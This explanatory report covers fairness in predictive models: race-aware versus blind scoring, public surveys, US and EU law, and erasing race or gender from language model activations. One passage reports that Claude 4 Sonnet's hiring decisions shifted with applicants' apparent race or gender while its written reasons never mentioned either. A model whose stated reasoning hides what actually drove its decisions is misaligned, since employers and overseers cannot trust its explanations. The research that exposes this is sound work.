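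Supporters of aware models argue that race is relevant to the diabetes test because the test's value depends on the chance of finding the disease, which differs between the two patients. Defenders of blind models can answer that the Asian patient's 2% risk is only a group average, and that it is unfair to judge people by what others in their group have done. But all statistical prediction involves judging people by others. Using past arrests, for example, means judging a defendant by what other people with the same record did. Deleting gender doesn't avoid this either. Nyarko and colleagues cite evidence that tools without gender overestimate women's risk of reoffending, which happens because the predictions for women are partly based on how men behave.

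Defenders of equal treatment therefore need to explain why using race is worse than using a past arrest. One reason is that governments have long used race to oppress people. This is a better reason than people's inability to choose or change their race, since they can't change their age either, and few object to using age in a cancer model. The history of oppression matters most when a high score leads to punishment or refusal. A defendant who stays in jail partly because of race has a serious complaint even if the estimate is accurate. The White patient has much less to complain about, since the test would probably do more harm than good.

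Deleting the attribute also doesn't fully satisfy the principle, because the score still uses other inputs partly as proxies for a person's group. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method removes this proxy effect.

### Crude categories

A model can use only the racial categories in its data, and these describe people badly. The label "Asian" covers groups with different diabetes risks, and the creatinine difference behind the kidney multiplier was not found in a South African study. The recorded category can also be arbitrary, as with the patient whose birth score depended on which parent's ethnicity the doctor entered. Critics conclude that care should not depend on such an unreliable label.

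The problem with this conclusion is that deleting race puts everyone in one category, which is even cruder than the racial categories. Suppose half of a group's 1,000 members have a 3% risk of a disease and half have a 1% risk, but the records give them all the same label. A model that doesn't use race estimates a 1.2% risk for everyone in the group. The threshold for a test is 1.5%, so no one in the group is tested, including the 500 people whose risk is 3%.

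| Information in the model | Members tested | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No label | None | 0 |
| One label for the whole group | All 1,000 | 5 units |
| A label for each half | The 500 at higher risk | 7.5 units |

The crude label is better than none for the group as a whole, but because of it, 500 people get a test that does them more harm than good. Finer labels would fix that if the data included enough people with each label. Better still, a developer can sometimes directly measure what race was a proxy for, as the second blood test does for kidney function.

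The criticism is much stronger when a model moves to a new country, where an imported race term may be worse than none.

### What a race term teaches

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that race-based medicine teaches people to see race as biological. Her book *Fatal Invention* (2011) argues that people invented race as a political category to justify inequality. A formula that changes a test result because a patient is Black treats race as a fact about the patient's body. Doctors and patients who see such formulas may learn to explain racial gaps in health by biology and stop looking for causes such as pollution, poor housing or worse care. This could harm even patients whose own scores were accurate, and a comparison of net benefit would not include that harm.

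The kidney multiplier is a good example because doctors used a doubtful belief about Black people's muscles to explain a statistical difference. But one example can't show how often a race term changes what doctors believe, or whether they drop the belief when the formula changes.

A race term can also represent social causes, such as the unequal screening that Zink and colleagues suspect in their cancer data, and a calculator could display a note explaining this. Deleting the term can mislead doctors too. If a tool gives otherwise similar Black and White women the same risk of advanced breast cancer when Black women's risk is higher, it hides an inequality that Roberts would want doctors to notice.

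Her argument carries more weight when patients would lose less from leaving race out. Adding race to the heart disease model brought only a small gain, which even a small effect on doctors' beliefs could outweigh. Deletion is harder to justify for the breast cancer model, which badly underestimated Black women's risk when race was left out. The argument also gives little reason to delete age from a medical model or gender from a lender's model.

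### The risk of abuse

Some organizations that use predictive models may want to discriminate, and others are careless. If regulators let models use race whenever it helped the group concerned, these organizations could claim that their use of it was helpful. Testing that claim takes data, access to the model and statistical skill, but it is easy to check whether race is an input. A complete ban might therefore protect people better than a rule with exceptions, even if some of the exceptions would do good.

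However, a ban on the input does little to stop someone determined to discriminate. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, cite redlining, in which US financial firms refused to serve neighborhoods that were mostly Black and needed only an address to do so. A model with thousands of inputs offers many more proxies, so a regulator who wants to catch discrimination has to examine the model's results anyway.

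Nyarko and colleagues acknowledge that weakening the norm against using sensitive attributes could lead to abuse. They suggest keeping models without the attribute as the default and demanding strong evidence from anyone who wants an exception. A policymaker would build one model with the attribute and one without it, and choose the first only if it gave members of the protected group greater benefits or lighter burdens.

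In the audit of personal loans, this rule would probably exclude race, because using race would reduce approvals of Black applicants. It might allow gender, because more women would get loans. But a man denied a loan as a result could fairly object that the rule doesn't count his loss. The lender and the regulator could also disagree about whether a risky loan benefits the borrower.

### Whether people still prefer blinding when it backfires

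People often describe blind models as a moral minimum. Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people keep this view when blinding harms the groups it is meant to protect. In July 2020, they surveyed 1,009 US adults about tools that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Half considered race and half considered gender. Each participant chose between a blind tool and one that used the attribute, then rated how strongly they preferred their choice.

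A control group of 126 people received no further information. Among those asked about race, 90% preferred the blind tool, and 76% strongly preferred it. Among those asked about gender, 65% preferred the blind tool.

Another 120 people first read a short summary of an expert argument. For race, the argument was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three past arrests are a weaker sign of danger for a Black man and a blind tool overestimates his risk. For gender, it was that women commit fewer violent crimes, so a blind tool overestimates their risk. The average preference in this group was close to zero for both attributes, on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer using the attribute). The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) but only borderline for gender (p = 0.048). Separate surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers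 found shifts of similar size.

An average near zero may mean that people were divided rather than indifferent. They also read only one side, and someone who had read Roberts's argument as well might have changed their mind less.

A third group of 613 people saw release rates instead of a written argument. The tool that ignored race always released 50% of both Black and white defendants. The tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, and the more Black defendants it released, the fewer white defendants it released. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released but never reached the level the written argument produced.

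Nyarko and colleagues suspect that the examples in the written argument were easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that only the written argument, not the figures, included an explanation of why using race would make the tool more accurate. Many readers who chose the tool that used race wrote that it would predict better, and almost none clearly said that they wanted more Black defendants released. Accuracy may have persuaded them as much as fairness to Black defendants did.

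People in the control group answered the race question almost exactly like those who learned that using race would release fewer Black defendants. This suggests that many people oppose using race because they assume it will hurt Black defendants. Yet when participants had to choose between two reasons for blinding, only 25% of the control group and 32% of the other participants chose protecting the disadvantaged group. The rest chose treating people as individuals. Many of them, however, also became more open to using race when it would help Black defendants.

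Earlier surveys that Nyarko and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one survey of 100 people, 21% thought it fair to use race in such a tool, and 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate. In another, people generally preferred blind tools even when these led to unequal accuracy or unequal release rates. Some people's support for blinding clearly depends on its effects, but others seem to support it on principle.

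### Auditing a model and predicting with it

To compare a model's results across groups, an auditor needs to know each person's group, but the model doesn't need it as an input, and the comparison doesn't change anyone's score. A model that uses the attribute needs it for every new person, and its value can change the decision about that person.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' race to discover bias in the health score that predicted spending, but the manufacturer could reduce that bias without using race as an input to the score.

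Most people who oppose aware models can accept audits. An audit doesn't change anyone's score because of race, and even a crude category can reveal a large gap. Roberts objects to treating race as biology, whereas an audit examines how an institution treats people. Anyone who stores the data could still misuse or leak it, but without the data, nobody can find out whether a blind model is harming a group.

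Audits of small groups are often inconclusive. La Cava and colleagues examined 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital, grouped by sex, race, age and language. They calculated that an auditor needs at least 175 patients per group to detect a difference as large as that between rates of 20% and 50%. Every group defined by one attribute was big enough, but only about 65% of those defined by all four were. Only 20% of the groups defined by all four had enough patients for an auditor to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 50%.

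### US law on race-aware design

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Avoiding one can expose a developer to a claim of the other. A diabetes model that uses race risks a claim of disparate treatment, because it gives similar patients different scores by race. A model that leaves race out might lead to a claim of disparate impact, because Asian patients miss more of the tests that would help them.

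The Constitution also limits government bodies, such as courts and public hospitals. A government that classifies people by race must show that this serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The standard for sex is lower. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing tool to use gender to improve accuracy, but it didn't decide whether this violated the constitutional right to equal protection. University admissions were the most prominent exception for race when Nyarko and colleagues wrote, but in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A public body would now find it harder to defend a model that uses race.

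Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many ways of considering race need no such defense because they aren't discrimination. Developers make many choices when they build a model, and several versions may predict equally well. No single version is the correct one, so people who did better under a biased version had no right to keep that advantage. Kim would allow a developer to repair unrepresentative data or redefine the outcome after finding a racial gap, much as the health score's manufacturer did. She thinks some other methods are probably illegal and the law is unclear on many in between, including some that use race when making a prediction.

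*Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, is the main obstacle to this argument. New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion test because no Black candidate had scored high enough for promotion. The court sided with the firefighters who would have been promoted. Nyarko and colleagues point out that those firefighters had already studied for the test and taken it. A developer who compares models on old data, before scoring anyone, does not disappoint anyone in that way. The distinction seems sensible, but Nyarko and colleagues still consider the legality of their proposal unclear.

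### The US retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025, the federal government has removed much of the legal pressure on developers to avoid disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by LeadingAge). The order led agencies to end this liability under their rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) did so in December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in July 2026.

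HHS argues that the old rules went beyond the law and encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but an unintended disparity no longer violates its Title VI rules. Private individuals can't take over enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they can't sue for disparate impact under Title VI. HHS also deleted a provision that let programs give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. A hospital might have cited that provision to defend a model that uses race as an input.

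LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognizes disparate impact despite these changes. The federal law on employment discrimination explicitly bans it, so an agency can't remove that ban by rewriting its own rules. But hospitals now face less legal risk when a model that omits race harms a racial group, and at least as much risk as before when a model uses race. They therefore have a reason to delete race whether or not deletion helps patients.

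### The rule on tools for patient care

Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patients, from simple formulas to AI, and gave hospitals until May 2025 to comply. The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one, but it doesn't ban race as an input.

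La Cava and colleagues think that searching for tools with sensitive inputs is the wrong way to find discrimination. A hospital would have to review a cancer model that uses race to correct an underestimate, but the duty to search would not cover the health score that predicted spending. The cost of reviews may also lead hospitals to choose tools that omit sensitive inputs but work less well. HHS assumed that an organization could review all its tools in an hour, while the national review of the kidney formula took ten months. La Cava and colleagues would start with tools that predict outcomes already known to differ between groups, whatever inputs those tools use.

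The rule was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court had struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the list of voided provisions in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't include the one on decision tools. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability. The July change applies only to Title VI, but Section 1557 relies on older civil rights laws, including Title VI, for enforcement. La Cava and colleagues expected most cases about these tools to involve disparate impact, so it is unclear how much HHS will do about a tool that unintentionally harms a racial group. Patients may be able to sue under Section 1557 themselves, but nobody knows how well that would work.

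### The European Union's allowance for bias checks

European law has made it easier to audit AI for bias. Data protection rules restrict the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception so that companies developing high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, could use this data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI.

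The conditions are strict. The organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the sensitive data, share them with no other party, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. EU data protection authorities had asked for tight limits in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The ban on sharing could make independent audits difficult, since an outside auditor would normally need to see the data.

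The extension permits bias checks but doesn't require them. Developers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias, but the same regulation delayed it until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 4a is meant for correcting bias and requires the organization to delete the data eventually, so it gives little support to an aware model that needs each new person's ethnicity. An averaged model fits these conditions better, because the developer needs people's ethnicity only during training and can then delete it.

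## Erasing race or gender from a language model's internal representations

A language model can still detect race or gender in résumés after the names are removed. One applicant may have attended Morehouse College, where most students are Black, and another may list an address in a segregated city. Writing style also carries clues. This redundant encoding occurs in data tables too, but free text has no fixed set of columns to check or delete.

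Some researchers therefore let the model read the unedited résumé, then change its activations, the numbers it computes before it gives an answer. If the model represents race the same way whether it inferred race from a name or from a college, one edit can erase it in both cases.

### How a model represents gender

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, called activations, that every layer updates. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) covers 13 models, whose lists contain between 896 and 5,376 numbers.

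A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a feature is a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept. To find a direction for gender, researchers usually run the model on texts about women and texts about men, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

A linear probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a model's activations contain a concept. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and makes a prediction from the total. If a probe can predict gender better than chance, the activations contain information about gender in a form that later layers could easily use, though they may not use it.

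Moving an activation along the gender direction and checking whether the model's answer changes gives better evidence of whether the model uses gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) did this for four simulated decisions, after removing or neutralizing any explicit mention of gender or race. Changing the stated gender of loan applicants made a difference of less than 1 percentage point in the bad-credit predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. Moving activations along the gender direction changed the predictions by about 5 points per unit, on a scale from −1 to 1, with men rated as higher risk.

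The size of such effects depends on how researchers find the direction. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, moving the internal representations towards "Black" raised the conviction rate by about 20 points per unit when the race direction came from texts in two dialects, but by only about 5 points when it came from texts about racial identity. These tests show that a model's decisions can depend on an internal signal, but they do not measure how strongly real applicants' files activate it.

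### Setting a direction to zero or to a midpoint

Let h be an activation and v the gender direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·v measures how far h lies along v. Projection, the simplest form of concept erasure, subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Every activation then has the value zero along v. Affine editing instead moves every activation to a chosen value b:

h′ = h − (h·v − b)v

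A common choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The first averages 5 for women and 3 for men, so v is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 4. The second measures relevant experience. A later layer adds the two numbers and recommends an interview if the total is above 6.5.

| Candidate | Activation | Original total | Gender set to zero | Gender set to midpoint |
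|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, less experience | (5, 2) | 7 (interview) | 2 (reject) | 6 (reject) |
| Man, less experience | (3, 2) | 5 (reject) | 2 (reject) | 6 (reject) |
| Woman, more experience | (5, 4) | 9 (interview) | 4 (reject) | 8 (interview) |
| Man, more experience | (3, 4) | 7 (interview) | 4 (reject) | 8 (interview) |

The original model favors the less experienced woman over the man with the same experience. Both edits remove this difference, but setting gender to zero also makes the model reject everyone. Zero is far from the normal values for both men and women, and the later layer's cut-off only works for normal values.

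*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projection removes a concept with the smallest possible change if the activations are standardized, meaning that each number averages zero, has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. In the example, the first number averages 4, so the result doesn't apply. Real models can fail in the same way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that setting race and gender directions to zero worked on the open models Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be the reason.

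Instead of the midpoint, Cyberey and colleagues use another sensible neutral value, the average activation for texts that the model does not strongly associate with either gender. If the model treats texts that don't mention gender as mostly about men, that value will be closer to the men's average.

### How the midpoint compares with an averaged model

Midpoint editing resembles Pope and Sydnor's method of replacing each person's attribute with the population average. A language model learns from text that reveals race and gender, and the edit then gives everyone the same value along the direction that represents race or gender.

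The similarity has limits because the midpoint gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If women were 10% of the applicants in the example, the population average would be 3.2, below the midpoint of 4.

An averaged model also averages predictions, whereas the edit averages a number inside the model, and later layers compute the prediction from that average. The less experienced candidate in the table would be interviewed as a woman and rejected as a man. Averaging those two decisions gives a 50% chance of an interview, while the midpoint edit guarantees a rejection. Language models have many such steps, where a small change can flip the result.

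The direction can also capture more than gender. A regression estimates the effect of gender while holding the other inputs constant, but subtracting two averages captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the texts about women mention nursing more often, the "gender" direction will partly represent nursing, and the edit will remove some of that information too. Karvonen and Marks limit this problem by taking their directions from artificial scenarios in which researchers varied the person's race and gender.

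### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a method for removing a concept from a model's activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear probe can detect a concept exactly when all groups have the same average activation. Any weighted sum of the activations then has the same average in every group, so a linear probe can do no better than make the same prediction for everyone.

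Many edits can make the averages equal. Among all linear edits, with or without a constant shift, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and Σ describes how the activation values vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) standardizes the activations, P keeps only the part along the direction where the groups differ, and Σ^(1/2) converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts it.

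LEACE moves each group's average to μ, the average for everyone in the data, so larger groups have more influence on the result. In the example with 10% women, both groups would end up at 3.2 instead of at the midpoint, 4. In this respect, LEACE resembles an averaged model more than midpoint editing does.

LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that on new data, the remaining difference between groups grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. With several thousand dimensions, a few thousand examples may not be enough. LEACE is also hard to use throughout a modern language model because it requires labels showing whether the concept is present at each token, which researchers rarely have. Karvonen and Marks therefore chose midpoint editing to test hiring decisions.

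### Hiring decisions that looked fair in simple tests

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They asked language models whether to interview each applicant, testing four open models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B) and several commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

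Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias: a short reminder of discrimination law, a longer legal warning, an instruction to check for hidden assumptions, or a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple version of the task, the warnings seemed to work, and the open models' interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points.

The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the tests was about 12 points averaged over the four warnings, and up to 15 points with a single warning. The gaps always favored Black over White applicants and women over men, though gender gaps were usually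 smaller.

The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to be the main cause. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its stated reasons. An employer would not detect the bias by reading these explanations, but would find it by swapping the names and comparing the decisions.

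To test whether removing names was enough, the researchers used anonymous résumés and added membership in a college's alumni technology network. They replaced Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White, with Howard University and Morehouse College, historically Black colleges in the same two cities. The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. College names suggest prestige and other things besides race, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

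Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models by moving the activations at every token in every layer to the midpoint along the race and gender directions. Racial and gender gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points, including in tests with General Motors' company details and a limit of the top 10%. The same edit greatly reduced the college gap, although its race direction came from artificial scenarios unrelated to colleges. This reduction is the best evidence that the models were responding partly to race and not just to prestige.

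The cost to general ability varied. The table shows how much each model lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, starting with the largest loss:

| Model | Points lost through editing | Score before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% |

A loss of 3.7 points is large for an edit meant to affect only race and gender. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

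The name test measures unequal treatment convincingly because the résumés were otherwise identical. It can't measure whether the edited models choose better employees, because nobody knows how well these applicants would have done the job. The edit also removes an advantage that Black and female applicants had in these tests, so someone who judges a model by how much it benefits disadvantaged groups might prefer the unedited one.

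The tests left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders. Editing also requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a commercial model through an online service usually has to rely on prompts or the provider.

### What erasure leaves behind

Researchers often test erasure on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's gender and one of 28 professions. They try to remove gender from a model's activations while keeping enough information to predict the profession. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how well a classifier recognized men's and women's professions. Their erasure method, LEACE, reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. A developer who erases gender and then trains a new classifier may therefore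 keep only about a third of the improvement.

He and colleagues prove that some difference has to remain if gender and profession are related. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a professor. A perfect score of 1 for nurses and 0 for professors averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. If nurses must still score 1 point more than professors of the same gender, the scores could look like this:

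| | Nurses | Professors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Gender no longer affects the overall average, but within each profession women score 0.6 points lower than men. A cut-off of 0.5 still classifies everyone correctly, but female nurses and male professors, who make up most of the dataset, are now closest to it. Any noise in the scores will therefore cause more mistakes about them. Avoiding such differences requires losing the linear information about profession.

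He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. Of the images with a chest tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE removed the overall signal for tubes, classifiers could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis. An alternative eraser removed only the tube signal within each diagnosis. With it, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy in detecting collapsed lungs that they had lost under LEACE, and it hid tubes within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. But it leaves the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs in place. Applied to biographies, this approach would make male and female nurses harder to tell apart but preserve the information that a nurse is more likely to be a woman.

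Nonlinear traces of race or gender can also survive erasure. Suppose a number inside the model is −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with both signs equally common. The average is zero for both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing, but squaring the number reveals everyone's gender. A small neural network or the later layers of a language model can learn to do this.

Avitan and colleagues measured how much information about gender, or one of two other concepts, remains in 13 language models after researchers erase it. After erasure with LEACE, a small neural network could still predict the concept about 19 percentage points more accurately, on average, than always guessing the most common answer.

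MANCE trains a neural network to detect a concept such as race or gender, then moves each activation in the direction that makes detection harder. The moves are small and follow the pattern of nearby natural activations, to avoid damaging other information. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the detector every eighth round, because removing one trace of the concept can expose another.

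Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced average leakage from 19.1 to 1.5 points while lowering accuracy on a related task by at most 1 point. Gender was harder to remove because it is closely related to profession. The strongest version of MANCE reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 1 point, and in 12 when the limit was 5 points.

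MANCE has no guarantee like LEACE's. The network that checked for leakage was smaller than the one that guided the erasure, so a more powerful network might still recover some gender information. In one test, fitting MANCE took about eight minutes, compared with a few seconds for LEACE. MANCE also requires another search for similar natural activations for each new input.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data and then rebuild it. The first network turns an activation into a code, and training penalizes any statistical relationship between the code and gender. The second network learns to rebuild the original activation from the code and the person's gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the code can leave gender out while keeping everything else.

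The table compares their results on the biographies with those of Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, at about the same level of gender leakage. All figures are approximate, and the ranges cover different versions of Obliviator:

| Language model | Gender prediction after erasure | Profession prediction, new method | Profession prediction, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
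| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues treat 56% as roughly chance, so the LLaMA result keeps more information about profession but also more about gender. They prove that their method can remove a concept completely under ideal conditions, including that the concept is unrelated to everything worth keeping. The biographies don't meet this condition because profession is a clue to gender, so no representation can preserve profession perfectly and hide gender completely. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure is "not a fairness guarantee".

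How complete the erasure needs to be depends on its purpose. If a hospital shares activations and doesn't want recipients to work out patients' race, it needs protection against nonlinear methods. An employer wants decisions that don't depend on race. Karvonen and Marks came close to this by editing one direction for race and one for gender, although their edit isn't guaranteed to stop even a linear probe. For the employer, comparing decisions on matched résumés is a more direct test than measuring what a probe can recover.

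### Whether the biographies are too easy a test

Success on the biographies may be weak evidence of success on harder cases, because a few obvious words contain much of the gender information. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* makes this argument about a test of SHIFT, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. A person then chooses which unwanted features to remove.

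The SHIFT test used only biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, one profession was all women and the other all men, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. It was only 63% accurate on new biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Removing gender features and then doing more training raised accuracy to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

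But deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the training biographies worked just as well, with an accuracy of 93.7%, and required no sparse autoencoder. SHIFT also seemed to rely largely on individual words. Without further training, removing all 55 features that its developers had selected gave an accuracy of 88.5%, while removing only the 10 from the start of the model, before it has combined words into larger meanings, gave 85.6%.

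A reply to the critique accepts that deleting words works as well as SHIFT on this task, but adds that SHIFT could reveal a misleading pattern nobody had noticed, whereas a developer who deletes words must already know what to look for. The critique claims only that this test can't show SHIFT's value, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

The objection applies less directly to MANCE and the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues. Researchers tested both on the full range of professions and measured how well a new classifier could recover gender, which is a harder standard. Still, neither study compares its method with deleting gendered words, so it is unclear how much the more complex methods add on these biographies.

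Deleting words works less well on richer documents. In the master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied, a model could still recover gender after the deletion. The college test is also harder than the biography test, because deleting "Howard University" would remove information about an applicant's education as well as a clue to race.

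## Whether a language model is fairer when it represents race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that adding a signal for race made a language model's answers less biased. They argue that the bias arose because the model had failed to represent race. This case seems to conflict with researchers' expectation that erasing race from a model's activations will make its decisions fairer.

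### Word associations before and after alignment training

Companies usually first train a language model on a huge amount of text, which produces a base model, and then use alignment training to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Sun and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 9,232 prompts about stereotypes of Black people.

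The prompts come in matched pairs, one explicit and one implicit. The explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that, for example, black is more related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The implicit prompt lists the same two words and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Other pairs contrast unpleasant with pleasant adjectives, or words for guilt with words for innocence. An unbiased model should reject every explicit statement and, on the implicit prompts, give "black" to the negative word about half the time.

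| Type of prompt | Unbiased result | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment training removed most of the explicit bias but made the implicit association much stronger. A developer who tested the model only with explicit prompts would think the training had nearly solved the problem.

Part of the increase may have little to do with race. Base models often follow instructions poorly, which moves their scores towards chance, and 49.6% agreement is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that has learned to follow instructions will apply its associations more consistently, so a weak preference in the base model could become a strong one even if alignment training added no new associations with the words.

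### Testing whether "black" means a race or a color

Sun and colleagues think the aligned model represents "black" as a color in the implicit prompts, so its safeguards against racial bias don't switch on. To test whether the model represents "black" this way, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the smaller Llama 3 8B an implicit prompt and saved its activations for "black" and "white". Then they asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. If the saved activations carry a racial meaning, the answer "race" should become more likely.

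The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the model's layers. A positive score means the activations are more strongly associated with color than with race.

| Source of the activations | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in implicit prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them purely as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
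| Names such as DeShawn and Jake in implicit prompts | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| "Black" and "white" in explicit prompts | −0.051 | 0.005 |

In the aligned model, the ordinary implicit prompts score almost the same as prompts that specify colors, so the model mostly doesn't represent race when it processes these two ambiguous words. It is able to represent race, since the names produce a strong signal for it.

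Sun and colleagues then took activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the implicit prompts. This reduced the aligned 8B model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The association with weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%, while the association with guilt fell from 100% to 82.5%. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Each of these results comes from only 40 prompts.

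Further training worked better. The researchers wrote 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races, and training on them reduced implicit bias to 42.4%, slightly below chance. Training only the early layers also cut the model's agreement with biased explicit statements from 61.1% to 11.5%. But the example answers discuss racial disparities, such as uneven enforcement of workplace rules, so the model may have learned to bring up racial bias as well as to interpret the two words differently. Training all the layers also raised the share of responses without a clear answer from 0.7% to 16.8%.

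### Other explanations for the result

The model may be right to treat an ambiguous word as a color. A prompt that lists "wallet", "revolver", "black" and "white" doesn't mention people. Many guns are black, and many English phrases use black for bad things and white for good ones. When the prompt told the aligned 70B model to consider the words purely as colors, it scored 93.6%, about the same as the usual 91.4%. When the prompt used names instead, it scored 38.5%, meaning it more often gave the negative word to the White name. If so, the 91.4% mostly measures associations with colors and is poor evidence of how the model would treat a Black person.

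Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable for text that people will read, since repeatedly pairing "black" with guilt could reinforce a stereotype whatever the model's activations represent. The color explanation also fits "guilty" less well than "revolver", because objects can't be guilty. But a résumé or a medical note describes a person, so an employer or a hospital can learn very little from these prompts.

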